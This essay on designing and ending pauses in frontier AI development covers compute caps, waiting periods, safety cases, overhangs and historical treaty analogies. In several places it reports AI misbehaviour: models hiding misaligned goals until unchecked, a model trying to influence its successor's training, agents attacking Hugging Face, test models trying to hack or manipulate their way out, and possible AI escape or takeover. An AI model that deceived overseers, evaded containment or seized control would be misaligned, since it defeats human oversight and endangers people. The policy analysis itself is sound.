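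Because the cap is a percentage, it also gets looser as the company grows. If the company's compute stock doubles every year, then after just over two years 15% of it will be more than 66% of the original stock. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit as one option, such as 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026. That would keep research compute from growing, but it would widen the gap between what a company could use for research and what the limit allows. After two years of doubling, a company that returned to its old 66% share would have 26 times as much research compute as the limit allowed. A falling cap on training has the same trade-off.

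AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the extreme case, in which a company must use all its active chips to serve outside customers. This amounts to a pause on frontier training, but companies might still generate training data for later use, and people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. AI Futures Project is less worried about unused compute in a domestic slowdown than in an international one, because a domestic slowdown would probably be shorter.

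A company might also evade the cap by moving research elsewhere. It could sell another firm access to a model, let that firm use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Dean and Larsen count such outside computing and mislabelled research among the hardest loopholes to close. They hope to keep audit error to about 6%. If an error of that size let a company use 21% of its compute for capabilities research instead of 15%, research would go about 16% faster than intended, according to the formula above.

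Safety research could also get more compute without a cut in capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, so it would create no overhang. If a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, making this move early reduces the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research.

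That result suggests that safety doesn't have to come from delay, but it depends on how effectively extra compute improves safety in the model. A company like the one in Dean and Larsen's example would also have much less compute to take from customers, who use 19% of the total, than from capabilities research.

### Research that improves both safety and capabilities

All these plans need a way to tell safety research from capabilities research, which is as hard here as it is under a research ban. In August, for example, OpenAI said it was training its models not to exploit weaknesses in the systems that grade them. The company could reasonably report such work as either safety or capabilities research.

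Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. They admit they can't define this precisely, but think the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as companies can't make large capability gains through work outside the cap. A strict boundary would make cheating harder, but it would also make some of the most useful safety research compete with ordinary product development for compute, because research on how to train frontier models safely often requires training them.

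In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question by requiring publication. A company would spend at least a set share of its compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. It would then gain little from using this compute to improve capabilities, as with Plan A's open research. But companies would avoid using their best unpublished methods in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The project suggests starting at about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and rising to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

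Even honest safety work could add considerably to capabilities progress. In one of the project's scenarios, a company uses 70% of its compute for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities research. The scenario assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective share for capabilities from 5% to 10%. In Gan's model, committing a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

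### Keeping new models out of research

A waiting period is a required delay before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. It is meant to weaken the feedback loop of AI improving AI. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day period.

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect on two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. According to Lifland, a 14-day period maintained throughout would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay is longer for the second milestone, probably because AI does more of the research by then,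 so being limited to an older model slows progress more.

These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer period assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could try to avoid new waiting periods by releasing many modest upgrades to its own staff, each too small to start one.

The rule leaves a different kind of overhang than a cap does. Chips remain in use and training continues, so the company always has a better model than the one its researchers may use. If it dropped the rule, they could switch to the better model the same day. But the gap is limited to the progress the company makes during one waiting period. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, the newest model has about 7% more effective compute than the one researchers may use with a 14-day wait, 34% to 56% more with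 a wait of 60 to 90 days, and nearly four times as much with the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested in August. Faster progress would widen the gap.

A variant called a freeze bars all models above a set capability level from doing AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) treats freezes and waiting periods as closely related. But their overhangs differ, because under a freeze the gap keeps growing as long as the company trains better models.

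A held-back model can also be stolen, and the thief would not have to wait to use it. If the rule applies only inside the company, the public could get access to a model before the company's own researchers may use it. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because society would have more time to respond to new abilities before they sped up research. But a rival could use the model for its own AI research, and the company that made it could hire an outside firm to do research with it, unless the rule covered customers as well.

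Enforcement therefore requires much the same records as a compute cap. Auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was using a restricted model, account for all the company's chips, and check that research done by outsiders was not returning to the company. They would also have to identify AI research, so exceptions for safety research would bring back the classification problem.

In their post, elifland and romeo, two members of the AI Futures Project, rate compute caps and waiting periods as about equally good, with a slight preference for caps. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. They would ideally use both, but if only one could pass, they would support whichever was more feasible.

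### Compute caps or safety cases?

Another approach would slow a company only when its models are too risky. Outside auditors would review a safety case for each new model, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. They would stop development if they found the case unconvincing. Amodei favours a similar rule that would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. IFP proposes that companies move resources out of automated AI research if that research crosses a risk threshold.

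In August, the AI Futures Project thought a good version of this would be better than a compute cap. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when progress is faster and models can help with safety research. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose a safer but less efficient design. If auditors judged risk directly, a company could move faster by making its models' reasoning easier to read, or by withdrawing a model that staff caught trying to influence the training of its successor.

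The project nevertheless recognised that the judgements would be hard. Its example would allow each of three companies to run about a 1% risk of permanent AI takeover every month. The project called that level enormously high, but thought companies might still struggle to keep within it.

By November, members of the project were arguing that safety cases should not set the pace yet. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and they might officially approve dangerous models. Regulators could also favour one company over another. A percentage cap is easier to apply equally because auditors can compare compute figures more objectively than arguments about risk.

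Westover also objects that a model can be dangerous to develop even if nobody deploys it. As a company's models approach a dangerous level of capability, its algorithms become more valuable to steal, and its security may not be good enough to protect them. Rules that block only deployment let those algorithms accumulate. A safety case could reduce this problem if auditors also considered theft and if failing the review stopped research as well as deployment. A company that failed would then face a full pause with no fixed end date, and would need some way to do the safety research that might persuade the auditors.

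Events in 2026 give some support to Westover's concern about judgement. In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its own slowdown four days later. By early September, Fortune reported that Anthropic had also paused some training. The two companies had different models and evidence, so their decisions were not necessarily inconsistent. But a review process whose conclusion can change within three weeks does little to assure rivals that a company will stop in time.

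OpenAI has since adopted safety cases for its models, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. A compute cap could work alongside such reviews by slowing research while auditors learned how to judge risk, and a failed review could still stop a particular model. Westover also wants risk assessments to inform the pace of development, but would restrict research now instead of waiting for the assessments to become reliable.

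## How can a pause be lifted without a jump?

OpenAI could end its eleven-day September pause all at once because almost nothing had built up. But in the earlier three-year example, growing hardware and better algorithms left a 216-fold overhang, and the way the halt ended would determine how fast developers used up that overhang.

A pause can end on a date that governments fix in advance, when they agree that certain conditions hold, or through a series of increases in what developers may train. It can also collapse, and this is likely enough that a good design has to limit the jump in that case too.

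### A fixed expiry date

An expiry date is the simplest ending to write into law. Legislators may accept a temporary ban when they would reject a permanent one, because opponents know how long it will last and officials cannot keep their new powers indefinitely.

A pause with a fixed end date lapses whether or not anyone has solved the problems that led to it. A known date could also make the jump faster than a surprise repeal would. Developers could install chips, try new methods in small runs and sign power contracts beforehand, then start their largest run on the first legal day.

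Governments could promise to agree on new rules before the old ones expire, but such promises often fail. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* describes how the two countries were expected to negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, as they had for earlier agreements. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites, and the treaty expired in February 2026 before talks had begun. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, President Putin proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for one more year. President Trump declined and said he would seek a wider agreement that included China.

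An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping its limits in force, or raising them slowly, until the parties agreed on something else. Some restraint would then remain even if talks failed.

### What happened after the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. They agreed to scrap many ships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. They later extended this pause to the end of 1936. The treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

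The navies concentrated on what the treaty did not limit. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so all five navies built cruisers close to the maximum size. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on a total for cruisers until 1930. A compute cap that limits each training run but not the number of runs has the same weakness.

Navies also gave old battleships new engines and thicker deck armour. The United States and Japan turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which replaced the battleship as the most important type of warship in the Second World War. Two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. AI developers who could not do large training runs might similarly put more work into a different kind of AI, which might turn out to matter more.

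The treaty could end no earlier than December 1936, and a country had to give two years' notice to leave. Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. That November, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japanese designers had started work on it in 1934, while the treaty was still in force.

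The *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, five years after the treaty lapsed. The new designs were ready at once, but battleships take years to build, and some of the industry had shrunk during the pause. Britain had lost so much capacity to make armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

AI developers would wait much less if their chips were already installed. The naval case therefore suggests that limits on hardware and factories slow a rebound more than limits on use do. It also shows that a long notice period gives everyone time to prepare, including the country that is leaving.

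### Waiting for conditions to be met

Scher and colleagues don't specify the exact conditions for ending the MIRI agreement's halt, but they suggest several. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Any further development would take place in a cautious project that the whole world could monitor. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power or international stability.

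The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement does not include a procedure for deciding when either condition holds.

The table suggests how governments might measure the main conditions from both documents.

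| Condition | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A record of solving alignment problems | Researchers predict how new models will behave, then test the predictions | The pause bans the stronger models that would provide the best test |
| Scientific consensus | Repeated surveys of researchers | Governments must agree on whom to ask and how much dissent to allow |
| Controls on misuse and proliferation | Inspections and simulated attempts to steal models | A successful theft may go unnoticed |
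| A globally monitored project | Inspectors confirm that they have full access | People will disagree about what counts as cautious |
| Strong public support | Polls, referendums or votes in parliaments | Countries may disagree, and some people cannot speak freely |

Surveys could show how researchers' views of the risk were changing. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments could ask the same question every year and require the share to fall below an agreed level before lifting the pause. But a long pause would change who worked in the field, so the share could fall because worried researchers had left.

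The alignment conditions are harder to measure. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, explains that a capable model with the wrong goals might realise that its goals are wrong and hide them until it no longer had to. Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety. Researchers could learn more from models closer to the dangerous level, but a strict halt prevents anyone from training them.

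Some versions of a long halt set more concrete conditions for ending it. Larsen mentions lie detectors for AI, enhanced human intelligence and "uploads", which are human minds running on computers. It would be fairly easy to tell whether any of these existed, but harder to show that they made superintelligence safe, since a lie detector that works on today's models might fail on a stronger one.

Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could veto an end to the halt. Their judgement would be hard to separate from their interests, because the country with more chips would gain more from an early release. If one government thought the conditions had been met and the other refused to agree, the first might leave, and the halt would collapse instead of ending on the agreed conditions. An independent scientific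 panel could make this less likely by publishing its assessment before the Council voted, though it could not force either government to accept its findings.

Meeting the conditions would not by itself prevent a jump, because none of them sets the pace of development afterwards. The monitored project would help, since one supervised developer would use up the overhang instead of many competing ones, but it would still need a schedule.

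### Raising the ceiling in steps

A government can raise the permitted level of effective compute gradually until it reaches the feasible level. If both grow at constant rates, the time this takes is

years to close = log(overhang) ÷ log(annual growth of permitted level ÷ annual growth of feasible level)

Suppose that after the three-year halt, the permitted level rises tenfold each year while the feasible level keeps growing sixfold. The gap starts at 6³ = 216 and shrinks by a factor of 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 each year, so closing it takes log 216 ÷ log 1.67 = 10.5 years. If governments freeze chips and algorithms during the release, the gap shrinks tenfold each year and closes in 2.3 years.

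| What keeps growing during the release | Growth of feasible level | Overhang after two years | Years to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 6 times a year | 78 | 10.5 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times a year | 19 | 4.5 |
| Chips only | 2 times a year | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Neither | None | 2.2 | 2.3 |

If the ceiling rises more slowly than the feasible level, the gap widens. If the ceiling rose fivefold a year while the feasible level rose sixfold, the overhang would grow by 20% a year, from 216 to more than 1,300 after ten years. Developers would train better models every year, so the public might think the release was going well, even as the jump that would follow a collapse grew larger.

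By the end of the 10.5-year release, permitted effective compute would be more than 30 billion times its starting level, compared with 216 times if chips and algorithms had stopped improving. Models would probably become dangerous long before permitted compute caught up with feasible compute. A slow release is therefore useful mainly if governments also slow the growth of feasible compute.

Regulators would have to translate the schedule into a compute cap. If efficiency tripled each year and developers could use every new method, a cap that rose 3.3-fold a year would let effective compute rise tenfold a year. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, the same cap would allow 33-fold growth. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing how well models trained at each level perform before raising the cap again.

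The size and spacing of the steps also matter. A tenfold rise once a year would itself be a substantial jump. Monthly rises of 21% would compound to about the same annual growth, but would leave little time to train and test a model between rises. Rises of about 3.2-fold every six months would close a 216-fold gap in five steps if chips and algorithms were frozen.

The MIRI agreement would need a longer schedule because its cap is so low. The largest data centre could already exceed the cap about 10,000-fold. If the chip stock stayed constant for 20 years and the research ban cut algorithmic progress by 90%, better algorithms would multiply that gap by 9. The overhang would then be about 90,000-fold, and closing it at tenfold a year would take about five years if chips and algorithms stayed frozen during that time.

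### Plan A's schedule

Plan A would raise a ceiling on capability instead of one on compute. The AI Futures Project calls this its capability scaling strategy.

All new training stops after the 2029 deal. Larsen explains that training resumes in January 2030, once both governments are confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. If they were not confident, they could extend the pause.

Companies then develop AI quickly under supervision. Astral Codex Ten describes the two governments raising the ceiling together and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s progress halts at systems that are about as good as the best human experts but faster and cheaper, which the AI Futures Project calls "top-expert-dominating AI".

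The halt comes at this level because the plan's supporters think their precautions could contain AI at the level of top experts, but not superintelligence. Companies would run the models in closed data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned models and test whether they could hack or manipulate their way out.

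In the story, these systems solve alignment during the halt. The next step comes around 2040, when governments give trusted AI systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Astral Codex Ten says this last part is quick mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the halt could also continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Kokotajlo expects developers would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Plan A is therefore a conditional release too, but it divides one large decision into many smaller ones. Each step produces evidence about the next, which a complete halt can't do, but each step also gives regulators another chance to approve something dangerous.

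A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the halt could hold, arguing that millions of AI systems as able as the best human minds would escape political control however closely people regulated them. Someone replying for the plan's team cites the plan's rules on open research and estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040.

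The schedule also leaves a large overhang. Forethought cites Plan A's projection that the world's computing power grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At that rate, computing power would grow 3- to 32-fold over a five-year halt, and unused algorithms would also accumulate. When the halt ended, only the decisions of governments and their AI systems would keep progress gradual.

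### When an agreement collapses

The AI Futures Project discusses the risk of collapse under the heading "deal decline". In the same reply on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it puts the chance that the deal dissolves or weakens significantly by 2040 at about 50%. One of the plan's authors estimates the risk at 35 to 40% in the first five years. These figures are judgements, and Larsen asks for better research on how often comparable agreements have failed. Astral Codex Ten points out that the two START treaties lasted about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

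If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance of the agreement failing between 2029 and 2040 would be about 6% a year. The agreement would then have an 86% chance of surviving a 2.3-year release, but only a 52% chance of surviving a 10.5-year one. Extending a release makes each step gentler but gives the agreement more time to fail, so beyond some point it makes a sudden jump more likely.

Plan A would be especially exposed to a jump if it collapsed, because it lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. Tom Davidson at Forethought uses the team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Larsen gives a newer estimate of six times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to a collapse in either year, assuming that the relationship holds at much larger scales, which nobody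 has tested.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 12 times | 150 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | 625 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | 1,300 times |
| 8 times | 64 times | 4,100 times |

An intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take a month in 2033 under the lowest estimate, and about two hours in 2040 under the highest. The two-hour figure is hard to believe. A commenter on the Forethought essay objects that some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week, more chips will not make it finish sooner. But even a month would leave governments very little time to respond.

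Plan A proposes destroying the extra computing power if the deal fails. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return to roughly the situation before the deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could reach the other's. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running.

Davidson doubts that this would work. A country that broke the deal might finish its intelligence explosion before anyone noticed, or copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres. Its rival might also decide not to retaliate, because both countries would lose their data centres and the rival would still be behind. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each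 country would have only the chips it had in storage, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

Davidson concludes that the two countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and with them most of their physical economies. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could be catastrophic.

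Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts part of this criticism. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Larsen argues that building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and destruction are reliable.

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new chips and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. Developers would use new methods as they found them, so fewer unused methods would build up. If this proved unsafe, governments could add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the most efficient models may be harder to understand. Larger models can do more of their reasoning in text that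 people can read.

The table compares what each design would leave behind if it collapsed after several years.

| Design | Computing power left | Unused methods left |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, if nobody destroys the data centres | 100 to 10,000 times the 2030 level | Many, published for everyone |
| Plan A, if both sides destroy them | About the level before the deal | The same |
| The MIRI agreement | Existing chips, plus any growth the Council allowed | Few, if the research ban worked |
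| Frozen hardware with slow software progress | Existing chips | Few, because developers use them as they go |
| No AI chips and no supply chain | Very little for years | Depends on the research rules |

Getting rid of the chips and the supply chain gives the most protection but causes the greatest losses. Among the designs that keep existing AI services running, frozen hardware with gradual software progress probably leaves the smallest jump, because permitted models stay close to what is feasible. The MIRI agreement leaves a much larger gap between permitted and feasible training, but it keeps models further from the dangerous level for as long as it lasts. Plan A could leave either a modest jump or the largest one, depending on whether leaders carried out a threat that would cause very large losses.

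### Would a gradual release survive political pressure?

Every step in a gradual release holds developers below what they could already do. A company facing a 216-fold overhang, its investors and its government would all know that it could train a far better model as soon as it got permission. Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying data centres. Larsen expects tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure against regulation. A ten-year release would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

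Even under a carefully designed schedule, limits can end up rising in response to a rival's actions rather than a judgement about what is safe. This happened with the naval treaties of the 1930s. In 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that kept the 35,000-ton battleship limit from earlier treaties and cut the maximum gun size to 14 inches. They feared that Japan would stay outside it, so they included a clause that let them return to 16-inch guns. They used the clause in 1937 and raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 in 1938, both times in response to Japan's shipbuilding.

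Public pressure could favor a gradual release. Larsen also expects immense public demand for regulation as AI becomes more disruptive, and Plan A's dividend would give voters a direct interest in the agreement. A government could put the schedule into law, so that the planned release would go ahead automatically and a faster one would need a new vote. That might delay a company's lobbyists, but it would not stop a legislature from changing its mind or a country from leaving the agreement.

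Keeping the overhang small would probably protect the schedule better than any of these measures, because companies and governments would have much less to gain by abandoning it. Two years into the release, a developer who broke the rules could use 78 times the permitted effective compute if chips and algorithms had kept improving, but only about twice the permitted amount if they had stayed frozen.

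## Is it better to pause early or late?

The size of the overhang at the end of a pause depends partly on when the pause began. Suppose a government expects political support for a pause to last about three years. It could pause now, while models are weaker and there are fewer chips to control, or wait until models are close to dangerous. Its choice would affect how much researchers learn about safety, how many chips inspectors have to find and how dangerous a later jump would be.

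### The case for waiting

Safety researchers learn more from models that can do the things they worry about. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

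OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a similar claim in 2023, that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Both companies profit from building such models, which is a reason for caution about their claims. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that the most promising alignment research, such as MIRI's theoretical work, will need almost no computing power for decades. If that is right, waiting for stronger models gains little.

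Time may also be more useful near the dangerous level. Zach Stein-Perlman at AI Impacts expects that researchers will by then have better models to work with, a clearer idea of what dangerous systems look like, and perhaps political opportunities that do not exist yet. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concludes that people should give up some time now to gain time later. But the post acknowledges that the extra safety from slower progress in the final stage has to outweigh the disadvantage of reaching that stage sooner.

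A simple calculation shows when this trade makes sense. An early pause of T months gives researchers T more months with weak models. If developers later recover a share r of the progress they missed, researchers lose rT months with stronger models. If each of those later months is worth w early ones, the pause is worthwhile when

T > w × r × T, or w < 1 ÷ r

If developers recover half of the missed progress, an early pause helps only if a later month is worth less than two early months. If they recover a quarter, a later month must be worth less than four early ones.

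The value of w depends on when developers catch up. After a short early pause, they would rush through models that were still fairly weak, and progress would then return to its usual pace. The months they skipped would be worth little more than the months they gained. The loss becomes serious if the pause lasts until developers could build dangerous models, because they would then rush through the most important range of capabilities.

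An early pause may also use up political support too soon. Stein-Perlman notes that some policies do good only if they last a long time, and that repealing them early might be very bad. Voters would have to give up better products for years because of dangers they had not seen, while chips and unused methods accumulated. If they lost patience just as developers became able to build dangerous models, the government would face a large overhang without the political support to contain it.

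Recent history suggests that support for pausing grows as models become more capable. No leading company paused when the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. Amodei gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down. The first is that progress has been much faster since about the summer, because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

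### OpenAI's argument for starting sooner

In a 2023 essay, OpenAI argued that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner could be safer. It defines AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said many of its staff thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow "takeoff", the rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. It expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave "less of a compute overhang".

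A commenter on that post explains that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips might improve so much that the first AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. It could then spread quickly, and small groups could build their own. Another commenter points out that ten years of continuous research would have a different result, because developers would use better chips as they arrived.

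OpenAI's position was close to the case for a late pause. It wrote in the same essay that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced ones might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased training compute.

One objection is that companies in 2023 were using only a small part of the computing power they could have bought. If AGI had arrived very soon, there would have been a large overhang, because they could have scaled it up quickly. Another commenter suspects that the argument justified something Sam Altman already wanted to do, since he later raised money to expand chip manufacturing. Someone else replies that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's release partly to avoid speeding up the race, which does not fit a strategy of reaching AGI as soon as possible.

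OpenAI's argument depended on developers using up the available hardware faster than they added more, and they have since added a great deal.

### The case for acting early

Advocates of an early pause doubt that governments would recognise the right moment if they waited, because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would take. Scher and colleagues also expect an agreement to become harder to enforce over time, because AI may speed up its own development, chips may spread to more places and chipmaking may depend less on a few suppliers. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. The independent experts they cite give median dates for that milestone ranging from 2028 to 2033.

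Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help somebody build such a model, or be modified to do either. A model that is good at AI research could therefore meet this definition well before any model could cause a disaster directly.

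Once such a model existed, governments could not reliably eliminate it. Training places many copies of a model's weights on different chips, and developers save more copies along the way. The weights of a leading open model would fit on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it would have no way to prove this to a rival.

Because a few chips could run the finished model, inspectors would also have to monitor small clusters, including many that the MIRI agreement would leave alone. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far less burdensome than containing it afterwards.

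Barnett lists 15 changes that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Changes |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by reasoning for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
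| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; better methods for training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Methods for defeating chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

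Many of these changes make others more likely or more harmful. Eight of them can lead directly to someone developing a dangerous model, which may then be released. Losing track of chips makes better algorithms more dangerous, because more hidden hardware is available to run them.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but they suggest that political changes are easier to reverse than technical ones. Three of the four reversible changes are political, while everything in the "almost impossible" row is technical. A government that waits for better political conditions may lose control of the technology and be unable to regain it.

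Barnett nevertheless does not call for an immediate halt. He recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring tools, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks with China. Governments could also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power remotely instead. These measures would cost much less than a pause and make a later one easier to enforce. But they would not slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, so they preserve control over hardware better than over software.

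Pausing too early would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of losing a father to a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. But Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the possible harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from failing to stop dangerous AI. Grace also thinks a pause is unlikely to last far too long, because people would not forget a technology that promised such large benefits.

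The downside of pausing has also changed since 2023, because a pause now would leave people with much more useful models. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

### The same pause in 2023 and 2027

A three-year pause beginning in 2027 would have to control far more hardware than one beginning in 2023. The table extends Epoch AI's figures to both dates. It starts from a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 and assumes the stock grows 2.5-fold a year both before and after that date. For the largest training run, it starts from about 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, roughly what GPT-4 took, and assumes fivefold growth each year. The last two rows assume that inspectors find 98.5% of chips, as Plan A expects, and that hidden H100-equivalents run at the speed Scher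 and colleagues use.

| | Pause begins in early 2023 | Pause begins in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock at the start | 1 million | 37.5 million |
| Chip stock three years later, without a production limit | 15 million | 590 million |
| Largest training run at the start | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Hidden chips at the start | 15,000 | 560,000 |
| Time for the hidden chips to perform 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.1 years | 3 weeks |

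The projections are rough. Epoch AI's growth rate covers chip sales since 2024, and the estimate that the world's AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 implies a much smaller stock in 2023. The 590 million figure may be too high, because manufacturers now have less spare capacity to convert to AI chips. Hidden chips would also be scattered, so a secret training run at either date would take longer than the table suggests.

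Better algorithms widen the difference. If efficiency tripled each year, methods would be 81 times as efficient in early 2027 as in early 2023. Training a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods would then take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the 560,000 hidden chips could perform in about six hours. If inspectors in 2023 had missed the same share of chips, they would still have had years to find a secret project.

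The overhang would be about the same whether the pause came early or late, because it is a ratio. If the largest feasible run grew in step with the chip stock, hardware would contribute a factor of about 16 over three years and algorithms a factor of 27, together about 420. Without a pause, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year at these rates, so a 420-fold jump equals 2.2 years of progress.

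But the two jumps would end at very different levels of capability. If a pause had begun in early 2023 and ended suddenly three years later, developers could have jumped from GPT-4 to roughly the models of spring 2025. People have since used those models without a catastrophe. After a pause from 2027 to 2030, developers could jump from the best models of early 2027 to those that would otherwise have arrived in spring 2029. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The later jump could therefore take AI straight past the point where it can do research without people.

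On these figures, even a badly designed pause in 2023 would probably have done little harm, although nobody could have known that at the time. It might also have done little good, if Amodei is right that safety researchers could have learned little from GPT-4. Its greatest benefit might have been the chance to register about a million chips before there were tens of millions.

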